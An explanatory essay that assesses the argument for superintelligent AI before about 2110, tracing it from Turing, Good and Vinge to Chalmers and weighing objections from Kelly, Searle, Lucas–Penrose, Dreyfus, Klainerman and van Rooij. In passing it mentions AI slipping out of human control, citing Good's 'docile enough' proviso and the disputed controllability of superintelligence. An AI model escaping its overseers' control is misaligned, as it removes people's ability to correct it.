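# Is superintelligent AI a serious possibility within the lifetimes of today's children and grandchildren? How to judge the argument

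## The argument, its terms and what each step has to show

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best people at practically every cognitive task, from proving theorems to negotiating a contract. Nobody has yet built such a system. Mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have argued since the 1950s that somebody could, and a growing number of companies now name it as their goal. One form of the argument has four steps:

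1. High-level intelligence does not need a biological brain.
2. Human level is not an upper limit for machines.
3. Machine intelligence may go beyond what people can understand.
4. AI may speed up its own improvement.

The conclusion is that superintelligence is a serious possibility before about 2110, within the lifetimes of children alive today. A reader can accept some steps and reject others, and how much of the conclusion still holds depends on which steps they reject.

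### Terms

In this argument, intelligence means the ability to reach goals and solve problems across many kinds of task. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, similarly defines intelligent behaviour as complex behaviour that helps to reach goals. The argument can leave open whether a system is conscious, meaning whether it has experiences of its own, because the definition concerns what the system can do. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, also measures intelligence wholly by behaviour. He reasons that machines with superintelligent output would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

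Human-level AI does practically every cognitive task about as well as a capable person. This report's definition of superintelligence is close to that of the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998): an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom counts social skills and wisdom among these fields, as well as creative work in science. A superintelligence therefore has to beat the best chemists at chemistry and the best diplomats at diplomacy, not just the average person. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do many things worse than one person does. For example, nobody can hold a conversation with the scientific community. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, note that experts also use the word for AI that surpasses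 the combined intelligence of humanity, a higher standard than is necessary for the argument.

A serious possibility is an outcome likely enough that a prudent person or government would plan for it, though it need not be the most likely one. Homeowners insure against fire, for example, even though most will never lose a house to it. The threshold falls as the stakes rise. Chalmers thinks that even a small chance of superintelligence deserves attention, because the outcomes range from a cure for all known diseases to the end of the human race. But the threshold cannot fall to zero, because almost anything would then count as a serious possibility and the term would not help a government decide what to plan for.

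The window is the period the conclusion covers. A child born in 2026 who lives to 85 dies in 2111, so the window runs from now to about 2110. That is a long time in computing. In 1941, 85 years before 2026, nobody had built a general-purpose electronic computer.

### How developers make AI today

The leading AI systems are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with billions or more of adjustable numbers. Nobody sets these numbers by hand. During training, a program gives the network a stretch of text, has it predict the next fragment of a word, compares the prediction with the real text, and shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After trillions of fragments, the network can write, translate and program. Developers measure this work in compute, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs, and count it in FLOP (floating-point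 operations). They measure the rate of computation in FLOP per second. Amadori and colleagues date the turning point to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that showed how much a network gains from scale. In a second stage of training, reinforcement learning, the network tries out answers, and the program strengthens whatever earns a reward. Human raters supplied the reward for conversational systems such as ChatGPT. For the later "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering, much of the reward came from problems whose answers a computer can check. An agent is a model with tools that let it run programs, search files and pursue a goal over many steps.

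Developers can improve a system built this way by adding compute, data or better training techniques, without first having a theory of intelligence. They also do not know in detail what they have made because, as Müller points out, the programmer does not really know which patterns in the data the network uses.

### Where the argument comes from

The British mathematician Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, stated the core of the argument in 1951, when he said, "If a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than we do". Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, counts this remark among the origins of the idea of superintelligence. Turing added that people would feel "greatly humbled" even if they kept the machines subservient by switching off the power at strategic moments. His first remark goes from machines that think (step one) to machines that think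 better than we do (step two), but does not mention machines that improve machines.

That idea came from the statistician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly follow. The version most often quoted appeared in his 1965 essay "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". The flyingpenguin blog post *Good 1964* reprints a note in which Good says the essay grew out of talks in October 1962 and January 1963.

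Good's argument has three steps. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine would also be better than people at designing its own successors. There would then, Good wrote, "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first such machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This is his most famous line, but later quotations often omit the condition.

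Later writers separate two ideas that Good treated as one. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI makes better AI, which is then better at making AI. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement in which each round comes faster than the one before. Good's premises support recursive self-improvement, but they do not by themselves support an explosion, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. "Unquestionably" was therefore too strong. The passage also starts from a point where the ultraintelligent machine already exists, so Good argues for step four but takes steps one and two for granted.

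Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, contributed step three. In January 1983 he wrote in the magazine *Omni* that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that the world would then "pass far beyond our understanding". He used "singularity" for the point beyond which nobody can foresee events, and the passage is the earliest quotation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry for the word. Vinge (1993) in effect assembled all four steps in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a talk at a NASA symposium. He reported general agreement at a 1992 workshop on thinking machines that minds can exist on nonbiological substrates. He had little doubt that if people could build a machine equal to a human, they could build a better one shortly afterwards. He also separated "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong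 superhumanity", a mind different in kind. He suggested that a dog's mind running at enormous speed might never arrive at a human insight, however long it ran. He expected the new minds to produce still more intelligent successors on ever shorter time scales.

Bostrom's 1998 article treated superintelligence as an engineering forecast, concentrating on hardware and on learning methods modelled on the brain. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the subject respectable for many academics. Brundage (2015), reviewing the book in the journal *Futures*, judged it markedly clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than the earlier literature.

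The best-known popular version of the argument is a 2016 talk by the neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* Harris said that anyone who doubts superintelligence is coming must reject one of three assumptions: that intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems, that people will keep improving their machines, and that humans are not at or near the peak of intelligence. The first corresponds to step one and the last to step two. He also covered steps three and four, saying that machines would exceed people "in ways that we can't imagine" and would begin to improve themselves. To illustrate the gap, he considered speed alone. If electronic circuits run a million times faster than biochemical ones, a machine no cleverer than a team of university researchers would do about 20,000 years of their work in a week.

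More recent writing tends to start at a later step in the argument. Amadori and colleagues, who sort expert opinion in 2025 into three camps, describe disputes over how quickly AI will take over AI research, whether anyone could control the result and how much it would change the world. Even the most sceptical camp in their survey expects AI to replace people in some or most of their present tasks, but it doubts that radically new powers will follow. Someone who learns about the subject from such texts may never see an argument for steps one and two, although everything else depends on them.

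### Chalmers's formal version

Chalmers set out the premises so that an opponent has to say which one is false. He defined three levels. "AI" is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is far beyond that, perhaps as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who heard Chalmers present the argument, complained in a piece for the IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies) that he refused to define any of the three. The published article does define them. In outline it runs as follows:

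- Absent defeaters, people will create AI before long.
- Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
- Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
- Therefore, absent defeaters, AI++ will exist before too long.

A defeater is something that would stop superintelligence from being built even though it is possible. Chalmers defines it more narrowly, as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using a capacity they have to create intelligent systems. A nuclear war, a lasting ban or a general loss of interest would count. If "defeater" covered everything that might prevent superintelligence, the conclusion would be the tautology that superintelligence will be built unless it is not. A technical dead end is not a defeater in Chalmers's sense, but would make one of the premises false.

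Chalmers offered two main arguments for the first premise, both of which belong to the case for step one. One is based on the possibility of simulating a brain, and the other on the fact that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight.

The second premise depends on an extendible method, which is a way of creating intelligence that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Some methods are not extendible. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but doing it better does not produce geniuses. A perfect simulation of a human brain would give another human-level mind, and greater accuracy would not make it more intelligent. Ordinary programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are different, because an engineer can keep improving the program, the learning algorithm or the selection process after the system reaches human level. In a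 list on the forum LessWrong, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon add that software is unusually easy to extend because its owners can copy it, edit it and run it on more hardware. Chalmers wrote before neural networks came to dominate AI, and that shift supports his argument. If developers reach human-level AI with current methods, they will have done so through machine learning, which he counts as extendible.

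The third premise is Good's argument in mathematical form. If the first AI+ is better than its designers at creating intelligent systems, it can produce a system that surpasses it, which can do the same, and so on. For this sequence to reach superintelligence, Chalmers needs to assume that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which he calls a proportionality thesis. If each generation is 10 per cent more capable than the last, on some scale where such percentages make sense, capability grows by a factor of 1.1ⁿ after *n* generations and passes 100 times its starting level at the 49th. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent and so on, capability never exceeds its starting level by more than about 21 per cent, however many generations follow.

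Chalmers thought diminishing returns of this sort were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. He replied that small differences between people already seem to produce large differences in what they design, and that a modest gain in intelligence together with a large gain in speed would have some of the same effects. This makes the proportionality thesis plausible, but in 2010 nobody had measurements to test it.

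Chalmers's timing also extends beyond the window. He took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so someone could accept every premise and still expect the first human-level AI in 2200. A conclusion about 2110 requires separate evidence about dates.

### What each step carries

Step one has to establish substrate independence, the claim that intelligence depends on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of. The most direct evidence would be a machine that does the kind of thinking in question. Without one, the argument has to show that some other physical system could do whatever the brain does to produce intelligent behaviour. If step one is false, computers will never reach human level in every area. A few exotic routes to superintelligence would remain, such as cultured brain tissue, which Bostrom's definition allows, or the improvement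 of human brains, which Vinge listed among his paths, but neither is what people usually mean by AI.

Step two has to show that machines can be more capable than the best people and that engineers can build such machines. Machines that beat champions at single tasks support this step but don't prove it, because the definition of superintelligence covers practically every task. If step two is false, machines might match people but get no further, and superintelligence, which by definition exceeds human ability, would be impossible.

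The conclusion that superintelligent AI is a serious possibility depends only on these two steps. Step three concerns how far machines could go once they had passed people. A system might outperform every living mathematician, physician and lawyer, yet produce proofs, diagnoses and contracts that experts could follow if they took the time. Step three would be false of that system, but it would still be superintelligent, so the conclusion would hold. The practical difference would be large, because people could check the machine's work.

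Step four concerns how soon superintelligence could arrive. Even if AI research done by AI never accelerates, human researchers can keep extending the method as they do now, with AI as an ordinary tool. The four-step argument is stronger here than Chalmers's version, which relies on machines designing machines to reach AI++. It requires a smaller advance, since a system can be far better than the best people without exceeding them by as much as they exceed mice, and it allows 84 years of ordinary progress. If step four fails, superintelligence before 2110 therefore becomes less probable, perhaps much less, but remains possible.

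The four steps omit the premise that people will keep building better machines. Harris stated it as his second assumption, and Chalmers covered it with the phrase "absent defeaters". Harris thought that only something on the scale of a global catastrophe could stop progress for good. Chalmers was less sure, and thought the most likely obstacle was a lack of motivation or a decision to prevent the technology.

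Harris also claimed that the rate of progress does not matter, because any progress at all will eventually get us to superintelligence. This is wrong for two reasons. Progress can continue forever and still approach a ceiling, as the shrinking gains above show. The rate also matters because the argument is about what happens within the lifetimes of today's children and grandchildren. A field that needs 300 more years at its present speed would reach superintelligence two centuries too late.

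### Is "smarter than people" a meaningful idea?

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, objected to the argument's terms. In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), he maintained that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. Popular accounts draw intelligence as a line, with a mouse low down, a genius higher up and a future machine far beyond both. Kelly asked his readers to put eight animals on that line in the right order, including a squirrel, a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla. Nobody can order them correctly. A squirrel, for example, remembers the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human could do, but it is dim in most other ways. Minds are bundles of different abilities, and Kelly expects a machine mind to be another such bundle, alien to ours but not above it.

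Kelly is probably right that minds can't all be ranked along a single line of intelligence, but the argument doesn't need them to be. Superintelligence depends on performance across many tasks, and one competitor can beat another at many tasks without any common scale. A decathlete who wins all ten events has beaten the others even if "athleticism" is not a single quantity. Most pairs of minds are like the squirrel and the parrot, each better at something, so the two can't be ranked. That doesn't rule out a pair in which one mind beats the other at every task, as the decathlete did in every event.

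Chalmers had anticipated the worry and restated his case without the word "intelligence", using two specific capacities instead. The first, *G*, has to be self-amplifying, meaning that systems with more of it are at least proportionately better at creating systems with still more. His example is programming ability. The second, *H*, is something people care about, such as skill at a certain kind of reasoning, and a large enough rise in *G* has to bring a rise in *H*. If people can create a system whose *G* is greater than their own by some factor δ, each generation can multiply *G* by at least δ again, and *H* will eventually rise too. The argument still depends on the proportionality thesis, but it doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity.

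Kelly's second objection does not depend on definitions. He argued that engineers cannot optimise everything at once, so a mind that does everything will do each thing less well than a specialist. He accepted that machines will exceed people in many ways, but insisted that "no one entity will do all we do better". He pointed out that after two centuries of industry, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

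This empirical claim could turn out to be true, but there are reasons to doubt it. Trade-offs are limiting when resources are fixed, but the resources behind AI are not fixed. A new phone has both a better camera and a faster processor than one from 2010, although within any one phone the two compete for space and power. The comparison with industrial machinery is also weaker than it looks, because nobody can combine a crane, a loom and a racing car into one machine, whereas a software system can pass each problem to whichever component handles it best. Kelly himself expected people to combine different kinds of machine thinking into complex "societies of mind". If one of those combinations did better than the best people at practically every task, it would meet the definition, whatever anyone called it. More recent evidence also counts against his view that general systems must lose to specialised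 ones. Amadori and colleagues cite OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose reasoning model whose results in competitive programming matched those of the contestant ranked 175th among 150,000.

Kelly's argument still has some force when it comes to evidence. Abilities that go together in people need not go together in machines, and Chalmers agreed that it is an open question how far they do. A machine's great skill at programming is therefore weak evidence about its judgement in a negotiation. Anyone who wants to show that machines are approaching superintelligence has to examine their performance on each kind of task separately.

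### Two misreadings

Steps one and two, even if both are certain, show only that nothing in the nature of intelligence rules out superintelligence. People often mistake this kind of possibility for likelihood. A permanent base on the Moon has been possible in the same sense for decades, and nobody has built one. Showing that superintelligence is a serious possibility also takes evidence about money, motives, difficulty and time. The opposite mistake is to treat an uncertain outcome as not worth considering. A one-in-five chance of superintelligence would mean that it probably won't happen, but any competent government would still take it into account.

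The other mistake is to read "this century" as "next year". Chalmers wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, and in the same paragraph put its probability before 2100 at over one-half. These views are consistent, because showing that a particular near date is too early doesn't refute a claim about 2110, and establishing the claim about 2110 doesn't justify the near date. Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Good's date passed without such a machine, which is a reason to distrust confident dates, including late ones. It is much weaker evidence about whether such a machine can exist, or whether someone will build one in the next 84 years.

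## Step one: does high-level intelligence need a biological brain?

Step one is true if some machine that isn't made of living tissue could do what human intelligence does. The machine would not have to feel anything, work like a brain or be cheap to build. For many tasks, nobody disputes this any more. Multiplying large numbers once took a human clerk, and now a pocket calculator does it. Computers have since learned to play chess, translate and, in 2026, settle famous problems in mathematics, and each success shows that the task does not need a biological brain. The remaining dispute is about abilities such as judgement, invention or common sense, which may depend on something that only living tissue can supply.

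### The brain as a physical system

Chalmers argues from the possibility of emulating a brain, which means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly the same patterns of behaviour. His argument has three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine, in the sense of a system of parts that interact according to physical laws.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine.
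3. An emulation of it would be human-level AI.

Chalmers supports the first premise by pointing out that every organ of the body appears to be a machine in this sense. He bases the second on the claim that a computer can simulate microphysical processes as closely as anyone likes, and can therefore simulate whatever those processes make up. The third follows almost from the definitions, because an emulation reproduces human behaviour and he measures intelligence by behaviour.

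Intelligence matters here because of what it produces, such as moves, sentences, designs and decisions, and a simulation can produce these too. If an emulated engineer designs a bridge that stands up, the design is as good as any other. A common objection is that a simulation is not the real thing, since a simulated storm leaves the computer dry. But storms matter because of their wind and water, which a simulation lacks. The brain itself does not have to be a computer for a simulation of it to produce intelligent results. *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, a blog post about the book *The Idealized Mind* (2025), accepts computational models as a legitimate way to study the brain but questions whether neural systems literally compute. They may not, but a good enough model would still give the right answers.

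Someone who rejects the first premise must believe that something nonphysical helps control the brain. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is nonphysical, but he sees little evidence that nonphysical processes change what people do. If they did, some neurons would fire in ways that physics and chemistry could not explain, and nobody has found such neurons. He does not consider the matter entirely settled, though.

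The second premise is harder to defend in practice. A computer may be able to simulate any physical process in principle, but simulating every molecule in a brain would take far too much computing power. A practical emulation has to leave out most of the detail, and only experiments can show which details are unnecessary.

Chalmers also argues that because evolution produced intelligence, people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. This argument rules out the idea that only an earlier intelligence could have designed ours. It gives less support to substrate independence, because evolution worked with living cells throughout. It is also weak evidence about how hard intelligence is to produce, because intelligent observers will always find that evolution succeeded on their own planet, even if it failed on a trillion others. Chalmers accepts that a critic could attribute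 evolution's success to enormous luck, or to a history too complex for anyone to repeat.

### What simulations of worms and flies have shown

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons. Biologists published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986, but the map is not enough to predict what the neurons do. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals did not spread as models based on the wiring predicted, partly because neurons also release neuropeptides, signalling molecules that reach cells the releasing neuron is not directly connected to.

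Work on the fruit fly has been more encouraging. In 2024 an international group called FlyWire completed a map of the adult fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a working model of more than 125,000 neurons, built from an earlier version of the map. Each model neuron is very crude. It adds up the signals it receives, gradually loses the charge and fires when the total passes a threshold. The model includes almost nothing about the chemistry of a real cell beyond which neurotransmitter it probably releases. Even so, when the researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. They confirmed further predictions by activating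 the corresponding neurons in living flies. The model also identified the small circuit a fly uses to clean its antennae.

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen and colleagues built an artificial neural network with the wiring of 64 cell types in the fly's visual system and trained it to detect motion. Although they used no recordings from those cells, the network's predictions of neural activity agreed with the results of 26 earlier studies.

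These models cover only feeding, grooming and motion detection, and they leave out most of what a fly learns in its lifetime. For the three behaviours they cover, the pattern of connections between neurons accounts for much of the performance, as substrate independence would lead one to expect. The worm results show that a nervous system's organisation includes more than its wiring. But modellers can measure the effects of neuropeptides and include them, so the results do not show that any of this organisation is impossible to simulate.

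Researchers published larger brain maps in 2025. The MICrONS project, a collaboration of American laboratories, mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex with about 200,000 cells and more than 500 million connections, and another team mapped a male fly's whole central nervous system, with about 166,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as a fly's brain, so emulating a human brain remains a distant goal. But emulation is only one possible route to human-level AI, and today's leading AI systems are not copies of brains.

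### Replacing neurons one at a time

A well-known thought experiment tries to show that it makes no difference what a brain is made of. The version in a piece for the IEET has two stages. The first is a computer model that has a counterpart for every relevant part of a brain, each doing the same job, and is connected to the world through the same kinds of senses. The second reaches the same end gradually, by replacing the parts of a living brain with circuits, perhaps neuron by neuron. Chalmers uses the story to argue about consciousness. According to the blog post *The Singularity, Again*, the idea is that it would be odd for a person's experience to fade out or suddenly stop during the replacement. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) also treats gradual replacement as something people might one day choose in order to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems.

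Step one needs only the simpler version about performance. Suppose a surgeon replaces one neuron with a chip that responds to any signals it receives by sending the same signals the neuron would have sent. The neighbouring neurons receive what they would have received anyway, so they behave as before, and so does the person. The surgeon then replaces the remaining neurons one by one. If no single replacement changes what the person can do, the result is a brain without neurons that can still write a novel or run a company.

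A critic would deny the premise that such a chip is possible. Besides passing on electrical pulses, a neuron releases neuropeptides, grows and prunes connections, and responds to hormones and to its own energy supply. A chip that lacked all these functions would soon change how its neighbours behave. The thought experiment narrows a vague question about minds to whether a neuron has any effect on other cells that an artificial device could not reproduce, but it does not prove that a chip could do everything required.

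A second worry is that small errors would add up over 86 billion replacements. This would matter if the aim were to preserve one person's exact future. But performance only requires the errors to stay within the range that brains already tolerate, and brains keep working even though their neurons are noisy and some die.

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, gives the best-known recent argument that biology matters in *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025). A computer's program is separate from the machine that runs it, but Seth argues that there is no clean division between what a brain does and what it is. A neuron's activity is closely tied to its metabolism, the chemistry that keeps it alive, so a perfect substitute might also need a metabolism, and might then have to be alive.

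Seth may be right about a perfect substitute. But preserving performance is easier, because the substitute only has to match the neuron's effects on other cells. If a neuron fires less when it runs short of energy, a chip can calculate the shortage and fire less without being short of energy itself. Moreover, Seth's conclusion is about consciousness, which he distinguishes from intelligence. He treats intelligence as a matter of what a system can do, and he does not claim that machines must lack it.

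### The Chinese room

The American philosopher John Searle published the most famous argument against thinking machines in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the characters by their shapes, follows the rules and hands back other characters. His answers are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker, yet he doesn't understand a word. The man is running a program when he follows the rulebook, so Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

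Many philosophers reply that the man is only one component, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors, so that he was the whole system, and he still would not understand. The debate has lasted more than 40 years, but step one does not depend on who is right. Searle accepts that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, but denies that this shows understanding. A room that answered questions about medicine better than any doctor would be superhuman at that task even if nobody and nothing in it understood medicine.

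The Chinese room gives no reason to expect a machine without understanding to fail eventually, because Searle assumed that the room's answers never go wrong. It is still reasonable to predict that a particular machine will fail, because in people a lack of understanding usually shows. A student who has memorised the textbook, for example, fails when the examiner changes the question. Testers can check the prediction by asking the machine unfamiliar questions.

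In *Making AI Inevitable*, a study of the assumptions behind AI forecasts, Fisher and Severini (2025) count Searle among the strong sceptics who think intelligence can arise only from biological evolution. Searle's position was narrower. He thought a manufactured machine could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain, but he denied that a program could supply those powers by itself.

### Gödel's theorem

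In 1961 the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that a theorem in logic by Kurt Gödel proves that minds are not machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the idea in two books. The theorem concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules for deriving other statements from them. For any consistent formal system *F* that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can list, there is a sentence *G* that *F* cannot prove. In effect, *G* states that *F* does not prove *G*. If *F* is consistent, then *G* is true.

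Lucas reasoned as follows. A machine that proves theorems corresponds to some formal system *F*, so it can't prove its own sentence *G*. But a human mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that *G* is true, so the mathematician can do something the machine can't. The same reasoning applies to every machine, so no machine is equivalent to a human mind.

Most logicians find the mistake in the step where the mathematician sees that *G* is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if F* is consistent, then *G* is true. *F* can usually prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that *G* is true, the mathematician has to know that *F* is consistent. That may be easy for a simple system, but nobody has any idea how to know it for a system complicated enough to match everything a human mathematician can do. Human mathematicians also sometimes contradict themselves, and Gödel's theorem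 does not apply to an inconsistent system.

Chalmers adds a reply that works even if Lucas and Penrose are right about computers. Penrose thinks the brain exploits quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, but he accepts that these processes are physical. Engineers could then try to build a device that also exploits them. It would not be a computer in the usual sense, but it would be artificial, and step one does not require a particular kind of machine. Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, makes a similar point in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), which sorts sceptical arguments by the kind of computational limit they rely on. He notes that for Penrose, cognition may well be computation in some sense, though not the kind a standard computer performs.

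The theorem also has little to do with how well a machine performs. A machine that could not prove one unusual statement about its own rules might still discover more mathematics than all human mathematicians combined.

### Dreyfus and the need for a body

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the AI of his day in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Programmers were trying to write intelligence down as explicit rules and facts, and Dreyfus argued that human skill does not work like that. An experienced driver brakes without consulting rules, and a guest at a party knows what is relevant to a conversation without first ruling out everything that isn't. People acquire this sense of relevance by having bodies and needs and living among other people, and Dreyfus thought that no set of rules could replace it.

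The philosopher Jerry Fodor later raised a related difficulty, the frame problem. When a person learns a new fact, they somehow know which of their beliefs it affects without checking them all. Guerzhoy notes that the frame problem is computationally intractable in general, but nobody claims that people always solve it exactly, and a machine would only have to do as well as people.

Dreyfus was largely right about hand-written rules, and developers abandoned them for most purposes. But his argument applied only to one way of building a machine. As Chalmers points out, Dreyfus accepted that the brain might be a mechanical system that works below the level of symbols, for example through networks of simple connected units. Today's neural networks are of this type, and they learn what is relevant from examples.

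This reply does not answer the point about bodies. Perhaps some abilities develop only in a system that moves about, handles objects and bears the consequences of its mistakes. If so, developers would have to give AI a body or a good simulation of one. That would make the work slower and more expensive, but it would not make step one false, because a robot's body is not biological. A critic of step one would have to argue that the body must be a living one.

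### Klainerman on judgement and imagination

The Princeton mathematician Sergiu Klainerman makes a similar point in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), written after AI systems had solved several famous problems in his field. He expects machines to increasingly outperform people at tasks that people treat as measures of intelligence, but he thinks those measures leave out what matters most: choosing worthwhile goals, judging when to give up on one, and inventing the concepts that make a problem solvable.

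He gives three main reasons for doubting that machines will acquire these abilities. The first is that language models are trained on finished texts, which leave out the thinking behind them. Einstein reported that words seemed to play no part in his thought, so training a model on his papers doesn't show it how he arrived at his ideas. The second is that human thought depends on hunger, pain, fear and desire, which cameras and mechanical limbs do not provide. The third is that taste, wisdom, intuition and moral sense do not appear to reduce to algorithms.

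The first reason would be strong if imitation were the only way to train a machine, but developers also use reinforcement learning, as Klainerman acknowledges in a note. A system trained this way does not need a record of Einstein's thinking, because it can develop its own way of thinking. Klainerman also asks what measure of error a machine could minimise to discover calculus. Evolution offers a partial answer, because natural selection favoured animals that left more offspring and, without aiming at mathematics, produced a species that discovered calculus.

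Klainerman could be right that having a body matters. Someone who has never been afraid may be worse at calming a frightened patient or guessing what an opponent will do. But people learn a great deal from descriptions of experiences they have never had. Male obstetricians, for example, give good advice about labour. We would have to test whether machines can do the same across practically every cognitive task, and a lasting failure at tasks that call for human experience would support his argument.

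The claim about algorithms is the one that bears directly on step one, but the evidence for it is thin. Nobody can state an algorithm for taste, but this shows only that nobody understands taste well enough to write one down. Nobody can state the rules people use to recognise faces either, yet trained networks recognise faces.

This claim reflects Klainerman's view that reality extends beyond the physical world and that the mind explores this larger reality. He compares the brain to a radio. Damage to the circuits can stop the music, but nobody would conclude that the radio composed it. He adds in a note that this is not a theory of the mind, only a reminder that a capacity can depend on a mechanism without the mechanism fully explaining it. That logical point is correct, but the radio comparison fits the evidence about the brain badly. A metal box can block a radio's signal while every circuit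 still works, but no one has found a similar way to cut off a healthy brain from its mind. Brain damage can also take away a very specific ability, such as recognising faces, and leave the rest of a person's thinking intact, whereas a broken radio crackles or goes silent rather than losing only the violins' melody from a symphony.

Klainerman's other comparison counts against him. He observes that software needs hardware to run, but that describing the hardware does not explain the program's logic or meaning. Defenders of substrate independence believe something close to this. If the mind is to the brain as a program is to a computer, some other hardware could run the mind.

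### A claimed proof that learning human cognition is infeasible

Another objection is that thinking machines are possible in principle but can't be built in practice. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and four colleagues grant that human cognition is a form of computation, but offer a mathematical proof that producing human-like AI by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the computation required grows faster than any fixed power of the size of the problem. They conclude that human-like AI within the next few decades is astronomically unlikely.

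Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution *D*, and each example pairs a situation *s* with something a person might do in it. The data contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program, no longer than some limit *K*, that behaves in a roughly human way. The standard is very low. If *B* is the set of all possible behaviours and *Bₛ* the set of human-like ones in situation *s*, the program *A* has to satisfy

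Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *Bₛ*] ≥ |*Bₛ*| / |*B*| + *ε*(*n*),

where *n* is the length of the description of a situation and *ε*(*n*) is a margin that may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, for example, random choice succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and the program only has to do slightly better. Dr Ingenia does not even have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success is not negligible.

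Van Rooij and colleagues show that a fast method for this task would also solve a problem that Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 to be intractable. In Hirahara's problem, each example pairs a string of bits with one further bit. It is guaranteed that either a short, efficient program predicts the further bit perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the task is to tell which. A fast learning method would make this easy, because one could run it on the examples and check whether the resulting program beats chance on new ones. Since the problem is intractable, the fast learning method cannot exist. Like most results of this kind, the proof relies on standard assumptions in complexity theory, such as P ≠ NP, the widely believed but unproved conjecture that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve.

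*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies the gap. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce the task with *D* as the distribution of human behaviour, but their proof lets *D* be any distribution from which a computer can efficiently draw samples. Learning any such distribution is far harder, because some contain no pattern that a learner could find, such as the output of a cryptographic function designed to hide its input. Human behaviour is highly structured. For example, chess players make legal moves, and speakers mostly follow grammar. A method could therefore learn human behaviour well and still fail on cryptographic data. The proof shows only that no efficient method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

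To show that the proof must be flawed, Guerzhoy applies it to photographs instead of human behaviour. Nothing in the proof depends on what the examples are about, so the same steps would "prove" that no machine can learn to sort the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, or even to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Neural networks have sorted ImageNet pictures well since 2012.

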